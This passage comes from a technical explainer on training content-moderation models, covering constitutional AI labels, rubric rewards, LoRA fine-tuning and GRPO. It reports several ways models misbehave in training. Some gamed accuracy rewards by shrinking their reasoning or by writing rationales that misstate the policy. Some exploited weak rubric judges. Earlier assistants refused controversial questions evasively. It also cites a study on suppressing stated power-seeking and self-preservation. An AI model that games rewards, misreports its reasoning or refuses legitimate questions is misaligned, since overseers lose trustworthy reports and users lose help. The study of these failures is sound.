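The label comes from the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as its answer, rescaled to add up to one. A preference model then learns to give each response a score $r$. If $p$ is the labelled probability that B is better, the loss for the pair is

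$$-\,p \log \sigma(r_B - r_A) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and it is smallest when $r_B - r_A = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.9 asks for a gap of about 2.2. A label of exactly 1 asks for an infinite gap, so training keeps pushing the scores apart however close the call was.

This helps explain why Bai and colleagues got much better results from the judge's probabilities than from labels of 0 and 1. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited every label to between 0.4 and 0.6. This capped the target gap between two responses' scores at about 0.4. Without that limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

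The last step is RL with the preference model's score as the reward. The preference model still learned partly from human labels, which covered helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. Too much of this training made the assistant harsh or filled its answers with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". On the housing forum, a model trained too much in this way might praise every post.

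A preference label records which of two responses is better under the rule, but not whether either is acceptable. If response A calls the writer an idiot and response B says "fool", the judge still has to pick one. If the judge picks B, the preference model learns that B is better without learning that both are unacceptable. The label also doesn't show why the judge picked B. B is more civil but also slightly longer, and the preference model could learn either difference.

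Pairs of answers are most useful when the answers really differ. Kundu and colleagues found that preference models trained on answers from a model with 6.4 billion parameters were better than those trained on answers from models with 22 or 175 billion. They suggest this was because the small model's answers were more varied.

### A rubric of questions

Splitting the rule into questions restores both the threshold and the exception. A judge answers each question about a reply with 1 for yes or 0 for no:

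1. Does the reply challenge a claim or a piece of reasoning in the post? ($q_1$)
2. Does it contain an insult aimed at a person? ($q_2$)
3. If so, does it quote the insult only to report or discuss it? ($q_3$)

The rubric reward could then be

$$R = q_1\,\big[1 - q_2(1 - q_3)\big]$$

The reply about the chart stopping in 2019 has $q_1 = 1$ and $q_2 = 0$, so it earns a reward of 1. Adding "you idiot" makes $q_2 = 1$ and $q_3 = 0$, and the reward falls to 0. The first question prevents a model from earning the reward with empty praise. A classifier for other people's comments should leave that question out, because comment 3 is allowed even though it doesn't challenge an argument.

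Of the four conversions, only this one states the exception in its data item. It also exposes hidden decisions. For example, none of the questions covers comment 5, so the forum has to decide whether to add one about dismissing an argument because of who made it. However, the reward doesn't penalize problems that the questions miss, and RL tends to find such gaps. A sarcastic "What a thorough chart, shame about the last few years" might satisfy all three questions. Adding questions can also introduce errors, as it probably did in Levi and colleagues' video test. Liu and colleagues at Meta combined a rubric reward with other scores in one formula.

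### One broad principle or many narrow ones

The forum could skip all this work if it were enough to tell the judge to prefer whatever a civil person would write. Kundu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested a much bolder version of that idea. They wanted to discourage five traits in an assistant's answers, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation. They trained one preference model using principles written for each trait, and another using a constitution that amounts to "do what's best for humanity", in nine different wordings. The cleanest comparison used identical prompts and answers and varied only the principles.

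The general principle did almost as well on some traits. It did worst at discouraging an assistant from insisting on its own identity, where the model using it chose the intended answer only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. The principle worked well across the traits only in their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. That size threshold is surely out of date, since much smaller models are now far more capable.

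A second result favours the general principle more clearly. Using the principle with a broader set of prompts produced a preference model that recognised ordinary harmful answers better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harm. Kundu and colleagues still conclude that detailed principles give finer control over specific harms. They also warn that a model's interpretation of a general principle will depend on the culture, language and period of its training data.

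For domain rules, the identity result matters most, because many of them also have little to do with the good of humanity. A broad principle might well catch comment 2, but catching comments 3 to 5 requires the forum's own wording.

### Choosing and wording the principles

If a forum writes specific principles, their wording matters. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 495 candidate rules from Anthropic's constitution, the "good for humanity" principles, a public consultation and psychological research. They cut these to 185, mainly by dropping a reworded duplicate set of the public's suggestions and keeping only the suggestions that drew the most agreement or disagreement.

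A language model then rewrote each rule in two forms. The first began "The assistant should" and the second began "Choose the response that", the form a judge needs. The researchers kept 88.5% of the results unchanged and corrected the rest by hand. One faulty rewrite applied "seems like a friend" to the response, when the original rule applied it to the assistant.

Next, a small Llama model applied all 185 principles to 1,800 pairs of answers that people had already ranked. On average, its choice matched the human one 57.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Positive wording ("most reliable") raised the odds of a match by 27% over negative wording ("least unreliable"), a difference of five or six percentage points at these match rates. Principles about actions did slightly better than those about character.

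The pattern reversed when Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on the 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution. A judge compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained version, one principle at a time. Eight of the ten principles the trained model followed best were worded negatively, and eight of the ten it followed worst were worded positively. It won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but only 26% on being friendly. Across all the principles it won 45.5%, so by this measure training made the model slightly worse at following the constitution.

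The researchers suggest that models handle concrete prohibitions better than abstract ideals. They may be right, but the training data could also explain the results. All the conversations came from a harmlessness dataset, which would reward caution more than friendliness however the principles were worded. The best and worst principles also differed in subject, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of phrasing.

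The civility rule combines a prohibition, "Don't attack the person", with a positive instruction, "criticise the argument". If the C3AI result carries over, a trained model will learn the prohibition more easily, so the forum should check that the model's replies still contain criticism.

### Recovering the rules from past decisions

Many forums have years of decisions and only a vague policy text. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) runs the method backwards, starting from preference labels and searching for principles that would reproduce them. If $p_o$ is the set of original preferences and $p_M(c)$ the set that model $M$ produces when it has constitution $c$, the aim is to find

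$$\underset{c\,:\,|c| \le n}{\arg\max}\;\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\; p_M(c)\big)$$

where $n$ limits the number of principles and agreement is the share of matching labels. In practice, a language model looks at pairs of answers and proposes reasons for each preference. Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then tests each survivor against the whole dataset, and a filter keeps those that predict the labels best.

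The forum could pair comments its moderators kept with similar ones they removed. From these pairs, the procedure would ideally return the principle "choose the comment that criticises the argument", but it might return something useless. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, got the principle "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", which is a hot sauce. Later steps only filter the proposed principles, so a bad first batch limits the quality of the final set.

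Henneking and Beger changed the original method's prompts and grouping to get more general principles. On a dataset they built from five known principles, the original method recovered 92% of the labels, and their versions recovered 93% and 94%. On a real harmlessness dataset, the original scored 60.65% and their best version 60.75%, so real preferences are evidently much harder to compress into a few sentences.

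A constitution unrelated to the data, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, still recovered 56.6% of the labels on the real dataset. More than half of the method's margin over guessing therefore required no relevant principle. The judge presumably defaulted to its existing preferences, which overlapped with the human labels. But on another dataset, the irrelevant principles scored 47%.

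### What the judge adds to the rule

The same problem affects every conversion that relies on a model to apply the rule. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same principles and pairs of answers to measure how much the labels depend on which model does the judging. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they favoured the same answer only about 72% of the time. When a single model repeated the task, it matched its own earlier judgements about 80% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore noise, but some of it reflects different readings of the same words.

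Vague terms leave the most room for this. "Person" in the civility rule could cover the writer, the writer's profession or a politician the post mentions. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares the problem to that of judges, who work out what a rule means by applying it to varied cases, and whose decisions guide later ones. A forum can do the same by attaching decided cases, such as comments 3 and 4, to its policy text. Clifford and colleagues similarly had a model rewrite weak principles using examples where each had succeeded and failed. Different ways of applying the principles then agreed more often, but different models still disagreed about what the principles meant.

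Conflicts between rules cause a separate problem. Suppose the forum also wants replies to correct factual errors and to be brief, and the judge has to choose between these two:

> Response A: Learn to read. Your chart stops in 2019.
>
> Response B: Thanks for posting this. Rents are a complicated subject, and I can see why people reach different conclusions about them.

B is better on civility, while A is better on correction and brevity. A majority vote among the rules picks A, but a policy that puts civility first picks B, and the list of rules doesn't specify which method to use. In the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, a model given the whole list matched a majority vote on only 73% of pairs. The forum can avoid leaving this choice to the judge by stating an order of priority, or by rejecting uncivil replies and ranking only the rest.

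Human labels don't remove the problem, because people also fill gaps in their instructions. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers chose the less harmful answer and often rewarded evasive ones. The resulting assistant refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. For the Constitutional AI comparisons, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and the measured gap in harmlessness between their older models shrank.

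## What does supervised fine-tuning on domain examples achieve?

In recent comparisons, a finished model fine-tuned on domain examples scores well above the same model when it is only prompted. But much of the gain is specific to one set of labels, and it shrinks when the rules or the data change.

### The usual procedure

The operator first chooses a finished model to fine-tune. For a moderation model at NVIDIA, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, 2026) wanted a small model with open weights, image input and good language coverage. They chose the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, partly because the Llama and Nemotron alternatives had at least 9 billion parameters.

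The next step is to format the examples. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) turned 36 public datasets on hate speech and other abuse into about 650,000 training examples. A typical example pairs a post and the question of whether it is hateful with the target answer "yes" or "no". For questions with several categories, the target is a letter, which worked much better than the category's full name. They also removed about 25,000 duplicates. Where one dataset gave the same post two different labels, they dropped both copies.

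The operator then decides whether to update all the weights or use LoRA. They also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the public description of the same model, the company tried five learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$, chose the highest, and trained for five epochs.

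A model trained for too many epochs starts to memorise its training posts, so the operator needs held-out data to decide when to stop. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) trained their hate speech classifiers for up to five epochs, but stopped early if the validation score failed to improve twice in a row. The operator also needs a third set of posts for the final test, because choosing checkpoints on the test set can inflate the score, as it did for Ye and colleagues.

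### What LoRA changes

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds on:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin the matrices are, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the change. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or less than 0.8% of the original. The saving in computation is much smaller. For an $N$ by $N$ matrix, full fine-tuning takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per token and LoRA takes $2N^2 + 6Nr$, because LoRA still computes with all the original weights. In this example, LoRA takes about 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

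LoRA's practical advantages are mostly in memory and storage. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). One server can also hold many sets of LoRA matrices, so a moderation company could keep a separate set for each forum it serves.

Early evidence suggested that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, then tested the tuned models on abilities outside the new domain. After instruction training on code, the fully tuned model scored 0.414 on these outside abilities and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. After mathematics training, the scores were almost the same (0.559 and 0.567). *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that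 LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, although it can forget more at large learning rates. LoRA only partly prevents forgetting, since *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still found a substantial drop with ordinary LoRA.

The current view of how much LoRA can learn is more favourable. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if developers apply it to all the layers, including the large feed-forward layers that hold most of a model's weights, and use a learning rate about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. LoRA falls behind when the dataset contains more information than the added matrices can store, and sometimes when each update averages over a large batch of examples.

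Those experiments used instruction-following and reasoning data, but moderation labels should be an easier case for LoRA. A set of 40,000 verdicts on a four-level scale contains at most 80,000 bits, and even at rank 1, LoRA adds about 3 million trained parameters to Llama 3.1 8B. Long written demonstrations contain far more information than verdicts, so LoRA has less spare capacity when the model has to write replies.

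### Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety

NVIDIA's model, for example, judges a user's request, an accompanying image and an AI assistant's reply, and can apply a written policy supplied by the operator. NVIDIA trained it from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 in a single stage of SFT with LoRA. The LoRA rank is 8 in the paper but 16 in the model's public description.

The training data combined real photographs, existing safety datasets in 12 languages, examples of custom policies, and synthetic examples of rare violations. NVIDIA also included harmless charts and documents so the model would learn not to flag them. One person labelled each item in the image set, and other staff checked the labels and audited a random 10%.

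Singh and colleagues report F1 scores for unsafe content before and after the training:

| Test | What the model judges | Gemma 3 4B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | Requests with images | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Requests with images | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Text requests | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Aegis 2.0 | AI replies | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | Text requests | 0.80 | 0.85 |
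| XSTest | AI replies | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| WildGuard | Text requests | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | AI replies | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning raised every one of Gemma's scores, most of all for images and AI replies. Gemma was already fairly good at judging text requests. The tuned model's accuracy on MM-SafetyBench is still only 0.55, and it wrongly flagged 6% of a set of harmless document questions, compared with 1.5% for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

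The model can also write out its reasoning before the verdict. To teach this, NVIDIA had a much larger Qwen model write explanations and a second one shorten them. Without reasoning, the model takes about 33 milliseconds to apply a custom policy to a text on one H100 GPU, handling one request at a time. It takes longer with reasoning.

That extra time doesn't produce better verdicts on average. Across two tests of custom policies, the mean F1 was 0.85 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score from 0.72 to 0.83 on a game developer's policy but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on a film producer's. Singh and colleagues recommend reasoning for audits and policy reviews, where people need to see why the model reached a verdict. However, the explanation may be less informative than it looks. In NVIDIA's sample response to a question about dietary supplements, the conclusion that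 the policy allows health advice comes early, and most of the remaining text is about how to format the output.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

The Nemotron scores mostly concern general safety categories. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers something closer to a community's norms, antagonism between men and women in posts on Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social platform. The researchers collected 50,000 public posts, and 20 moderators rated the antagonism in each as safe, low, medium or high risk. The low and medium levels differ mainly in tone, much as they might in a civility rule. The researchers used 40,000 posts for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing.

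They tested one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters in several ways. The first version had the rules in its prompt. A second also received similar posts that moderators had already decided, and a third went through full fine-tuning. These are average precision and recall across the four risk levels, in per cent:

| Version | Original rules | After a rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the rules | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |
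| Prompted with similar decided cases | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |

Under the original rules, fine-tuning was about 27 points better than the prompt alone. Adding decided cases to the prompt closed more than half of that gap without training. The researchers were promoting a fourth method, so they had little reason to perfect any of these three, and a better prompt might have scored higher.

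Edman and colleagues found a gap of similar size with a smaller Qwen model. Its average score on 17 tasks from nine datasets was 50.4 with a prompt and 70.3 after fine-tuning. Most of these scores are F1 averages across categories. A version eight times the size, with 32 billion parameters, scored only slightly higher, at 71.7. A version with 0.6 billion parameters scored only 29.4, partly because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no".

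This comparison is less fair to prompting, because the prompts contained no definitions or labelling guidelines. The prompted model still outperformed the tuned one on three of the 17 tasks. In two of those three, the model had to decide whether an abusive post had a target. Between 85% and 88% of the training posts for those two tasks had one, so the tuned model had probably learned to answer yes too often.

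Findings also differ on how much worked examples help. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, concludes that three to five examples in the prompt can make a general model perform as well as fine-tuned specialists. Edman and colleagues couldn't find a set of examples that matched their plain prompt. The decided cases at Xiaohongshu may have helped more because the system chose them for their similarity to each new post.

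Fine-tuning has its clearest advantage when nobody has written the norm down. *VASTU*, the benchmark of comments that Reddit communities value, reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best prompted GPT model reached 0.62. Two 4-billion-parameter models fine-tuned with LoRA reached 0.64 to 0.71, and an even smaller text classifier, trained separately for each community, averaged 0.74.

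Asking the GPT models to reason step by step didn't help, presumably because a model can't work out a community's in-jokes by reasoning. Similarly, *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that the criteria moderators apply for more specific rules often can't be inferred from the official rules alone.

### Learning the labels instead of the rule

A tuned model may learn to rely on a keyword or its annotators' habits instead of the intended rule, as with the housing forum's quoted insults. A test set from the same source can't reveal this, because it contains the same keywords and reflects the same habits.

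Testing on someone else's data gives some idea of the difference. Girón and colleagues tuned models on each of three hate speech datasets and tested them on all three. These are the AUC scores for Gemma 3 27B:

| Training data | Tested on Measuring Hate Speech | Tested on HateXplain | Tested on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 0.679 | 0.605 | 0.806 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.913 | 0.844 | 0.914 |
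| HateXplain | 0.823 | 0.915 | 0.831 |
| Stormfront | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.950 |

In each column, the model trained on that dataset scores highest, by 0.04 to 0.13. Some of this advantage must come from the vocabulary of a particular site and some from its annotators' definition of hate speech, but the experiment can't separate the two. Models trained on a different dataset still beat prompting every time, so they had also learned something general. Training on Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and most varied of the three datasets, gave the best results on the others.

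The prompted baseline is weak here too, since the prompt only asked whether a text was hate speech. When Girón and colleagues instead asked Gemma ten narrower questions and combined the answers with a small decision tree trained on other datasets, Gemma's score on HateXplain rose from 0.605 to 0.802. This closed most of the gap with the models tuned on other data, without changing Gemma's weights. The tuned models might also score higher with different LoRA settings. For their larger models, the researchers applied LoRA only to the attention layers and kept the learning rate from full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines Lab advises against both.

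Testing a fine-tuned model only on the dataset it was trained on can miss failures on other data. After training on HateXplain, Mistral 24B scored 0.924 on that dataset, but its score on HateCheck, a set of test cases designed to expose specific errors, fell from 0.877 to 0.524. Other models trained on HateXplain did well on HateCheck, so this may have been a single bad training run.

Edman and colleagues measured the same dependence by leaving each dataset out of training before testing on it. The average score fell from 70.3 to 56.4, so roughly 70% of the improvement over prompting had depended on labels from the same source as the test.

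### When the rules change

In the Xiaohongshu experiment, the rule change consisted of four exemptions, including one for factual discussion of a single person that doesn't generalise to all men or all women. They changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20% of the dataset. The tuned model's average precision fell by 12 points, about as much as if it had ignored the exemptions entirely. The tuned model still did far better than the prompted model, so a somewhat outdated tuned model can be more useful than a prompt with current rules.

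The remedy is to relabel the affected posts and train again. Edman and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model in about a day on one H100 GPU, which would cost around $50 at the price assumed earlier for Olmo 3. Labelling costs more, because a moderator taking a minute per post would need 167 hours to produce 10,000 new labels. Someone also has to find the posts that the new wording affects before they can be relabelled. Lu and colleagues suggest searching for them by keyword and by similarity to a few examples.

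Their own method, CaseLaw, avoids retraining after a rule change. It compares each new post with a library of 40,000 decided cases and reaches a verdict by a vote among the most similar ones. Its average precision was 84.6% under the original rules and 82.9% after the change. But CaseLaw also needed the revised labels, and the researchers apparently didn't retrain the fine-tuned model on them. The comparison therefore shows only how the fine-tuned model performs without retraining.

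### Narrow and stable rules

These limits matter much less for a narrow rule that rarely changes and has plenty of labels. A ban on posting phone numbers leaves little room for interpretation, so the model could learn fewer wrong rules. Old labels stay valid, and a large set of labels is likely to include the rare exceptions. An advertiser's list of forbidden topics is closer to this kind of rule than GARM's "insensitive treatment of conflict" is.

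A forum that wants a model to copy its own moderators may not need it to perform well on data from other sites, such as Stormfront, as long as the forum's own posts and users stay much the same. Fine-tuning mainly has to teach the model the moderators' habits, provided the forum wants to keep them. A small tuned model can then apply those habits without processing a long policy text for every post.

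The forum still needs enough labels, and SFT only trains the model to imitate each one. Liu and colleagues at Meta tested whether a model could learn more from the same examples through RL.

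## What does reinforcement learning against the rules add?

If a forum's records contain only verdicts, SFT has no written reasoning to train on, but with RL the model generates its own. In Meta's experiments, RL improved the model far more per expert label than SFT did. It also caused problems, mostly because RL improves whatever the reward measures, which never quite matches the rule.

### How GRPO works

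Most of the moderation experiments use GRPO. For each prompt $x$, the model samples $N$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_N$, with rewards $R_1$ to $R_N$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

with $m$ for the group's average reward and $s$ for its standard deviation. (In practice, software adds a tiny constant to $s$ so that it never divides by zero.) Training then adjusts the weights to increase

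$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ compares an answer's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. A positive advantage pushes the ratio up and a negative one pushes it down. Clipping removes the incentive to move it further than $\delta$ in that direction before the model samples new answers. The last term is the KL penalty on drift, with the starting checkpoint usually serving as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At Meta, Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero because their models did better without the penalty. (Even then, RL tends to move a model less than SFT does, which is one reason it forgets less.)

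Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between scores. If four answers score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94, the last gets an advantage of about −1.73, although the difference may only be noise in the judge's scoring.

### Four verdicts on one comment

Meta's reward is the average of four parts:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{rubric}}\big)$$

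The accuracy reward checks whether the verdict matches the expert label. The format reward checks the layout, and the length reward checks whether the answer's length is within a target range. For the rubric reward, a judge model or human annotators assess whether the reasoning follows the instructions and applies the policy text properly.

Suppose the housing forum uses this reward on comment 4, "To quote my grandfather, 'you are an idiot'", which breaks the civility rule. The model samples four answers. The scores are invented for illustration.

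| Sampled answer | Accuracy | Format | Length | Rubric | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule, with a good argument that the quotation is itself the insult | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.43 |
| Breaks the rule, with no reasons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| Allowed, with a careful argument that the rule permits quotation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Allowed, with no reasons | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.33 |

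The mean reward is 0.5875 and the standard deviation is about 0.253. GRPO would therefore make the wrong but well-argued verdict more likely and the bare correct one less likely. The format reward has no effect in this group because all four answers earn it.

One such group does little harm, because every correct verdict in the training set still gets 0.25 for accuracy. But equal weights don't reflect that the forum probably cares more about the verdict than the essay. If accuracy counted for 55% and the other parts for 15% each, the advantages would be 1.35, 0.48, −0.52 and −1.30, which is the order the forum wants.

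Another solution is to reward length and reasoning only when the verdict is right. In the example, the bare correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.04 and both wrong answers get −0.83. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *GDPO*, compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, where they wanted correct, short answers. Halving the weight on shortness made little difference, because being short was so much easier for the model than being right. When they rewarded shortness only in correct answers, a GRPO-trained model's accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%.

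### Meta's three moderation tasks

Liu and colleagues tested RL on three tasks from Meta's production systems. They call them Task1, Task2 and Task3 and don't publish the rules.

They started from two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images, and Qwen3 8B. Judging by their names, these appear to be finished models, although they are sometimes called "base" or "pretrained" in the paper, so the experiments are further fine-tuning.

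Their main measure is recall at 90% precision, the share of violations a model catches when the operator sets the threshold so that nine in ten flags are right. Models trained only with RL, on a few hundred examples (661 for Task1 and 200 for Task3), often matched or beat models trained with SFT on tens of thousands. Adding RL after SFT on a few thousand examples typically raised recall by 5 to 15 points. The benefit shrank as the SFT set grew into the tens of thousands, and the researchers suggest that after so much SFT, the model rarely tries other answers during RL.

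Needing fewer expert labels matters because they are slow to produce. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Expert reviewers train for a couple of months to apply that standard, then produce a few hundred labels a week. Many of these labels need several rounds of correction, and each round adds weeks. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

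The design of the reward also made a difference. These are F1 scores on Task1:

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The confidence intervals are wide, so the test was evidently small. For Qwen3 they overlap, running from 0.41 to 0.58 with the simplest reward and from 0.51 to 0.71 with the full one. Both models improved by a similar amount, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The length reward did not help Qwen3, which suggests that longer reasoning is not enough unless something also checks its content. Even the best models had a precision of only 0.54, so nearly half of what they flagged broke no rule.

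### Training on the posts that divide the model

The researchers then reduced the training set further. They had the untrained Qwen3 judge each of 677 Task1 examples six times. It was right every time on 566, wrong every time on 76, and inconsistent on 61. (These add up to 703, so at least one of the figures must be off.) They trained separate models on different subsets:

| Training examples | F1 |
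|---|---|
| All 677 | 0.87 |
| All except those it always got wrong | 0.86 |
| Those it always got right | 0.79 |
| The 61 on which it was inconsistent | 0.88 |

These scores are much higher than those in the previous table, although both tables cover Task1. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so only comparisons within each table are safe.

This fits how GRPO works, since it learns from differences in reward within a group, and verdicts that are all right or all wrong get the same accuracy reward. Some of the examples the model always got wrong may also be mislabeled.

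A forum could use this before paying for any labels, because finding posts on which a model contradicts itself doesn't require knowing the right answer. It could run the model several times on a large sample of posts and send only the inconsistent cases to its moderators. But if the model is consistently wrong about an entire category, such as quoted insults, this method would never select those posts.

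Reinforcement learning needs fewer labels but more computation. Recall at 90% precision on Task1 was 0.17 with 8 sampled answers per post and 0.65 with 64. The number of samples in each update mattered just as much, with recall rising from 0.18 at 128 samples to 0.81 at 1,024. A team that tried RL with few samples could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

Reinforcement learning still costs little compared with expert labelling. In one set of runs, most of the improvement came within the first 2.4 billion training tokens. At 4,600 tokens per second on each GPU, the best speed Liu and colleagues measured, processing that many tokens takes about 145 GPU-hours. At two dollars an hour, that costs about $290, plus the cost of running the judge.

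### When there are plenty of noisy labels

Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT may depend on having a small set of very good labels. In a later Meta study, *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) trained models to spot adverts whose landing pages don't deliver what the advert promises. They had about 120,000 examples, mostly labelled by a larger model, and expected many of the labels to be wrong.

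Ahmed and colleagues cared most about legitimate adverts, because a false alarm blocks a paying customer. On these adverts, prompting scored an F1 of 64.1, RL with a reward for accuracy alone scored 72.4, and SFT scored 75.3. On misleading adverts, RL scored 90.7, slightly below prompting's 91.8. The RL model had no rubric reward, so this isn't a test of Meta's full recipe. But when a label is wrong, an accuracy reward reinforces the wrong verdict and penalises the right one, and Ahmed and colleagues expected label noise to hurt RL in particular.

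The paper's own method used RL less directly. One model summarised the advert and its landing page, and a second read the summaries and gave a verdict. RL rewarded the first model whenever the second's verdict was correct, which should teach the first to mention the details that matter under the policy. After three rounds, the pair scored 79.3 on legitimate adverts. The score had dropped to 72.3 after the second round, though, so the size of the final lead may be partly due to luck.

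### Shrinking reasons and convenient ones

In reward hacking, a model earns more reward without getting better at the intended task. Liu and colleagues saw a clear case when they relied on the accuracy reward. During training, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it was writing an almost empty explanation followed by "True" or "False". The rate of factual errors also fell, but a shorter answer contains fewer statements that could be wrong.

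Short reasoning doesn't always make a model perform worse. NVIDIA's moderation model, for example, did equally well on average with and without reasoning. The reasoning matters more if a moderator has to review the decision, or if the person whose post was removed wants to know why.

Longer explanations can also mislead. At Meta, models trained with RL but no SFT became worse at following instructions, and wandered off topic or broke the required format. Models that had SFT first kept a sensible structure, but increasingly wrote plausible rationales to fit the expected verdict, with claims that the policy text or the post didn't support. On comment 4, such a model might correctly answer "Breaks the rule" but wrongly explain that the forum bans all quotation of insults.

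Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured something similar outside moderation. They cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and checked whether its answer changed. After RL that rewarded only correct answers, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of 40 tasks. Where the reasoning ended up with hardly any influence, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

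Yu and colleagues could fix this with a little SFT on good reasoning before RL, or with extra rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and from which another model can work out that answer. This need not conflict with Meta's experience of SFT, because the two studies measure different things. An explanation can influence the verdict and still misstate the policy.

A rubric reward helps, but a model can also exploit the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions and had three stronger models recheck the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a much better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

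The most common grading mistake was to credit an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, a forum's rubric might require the reasoning to identify the insult and explain why the exception for reported insults doesn't apply. A weak judge could give full marks for identifying the insult alone, and RL would then do little to teach the model to include the explanation.

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can't correct for what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the better judge, frontier models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's answers better on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to what an answer should contain, and very little to what it should avoid. Moderation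 rubrics could easily have the same fault, because it is easier to check whether the reasoning cites the rule than to list every way of misapplying it.

### All-or-nothing confidence

Operators usually want a probability with each verdict so that they can remove the clearest violations automatically and send doubtful cases to a person. RL-trained models that reason first are bad at providing useful probabilities. The reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model states it, so the verdict's probability is close to 0 or 1 whether or not the model is right, and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes almost no decisions.

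Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. One is to sample several lines of reasoning, $r_1$ to $r_N$, and average the results:

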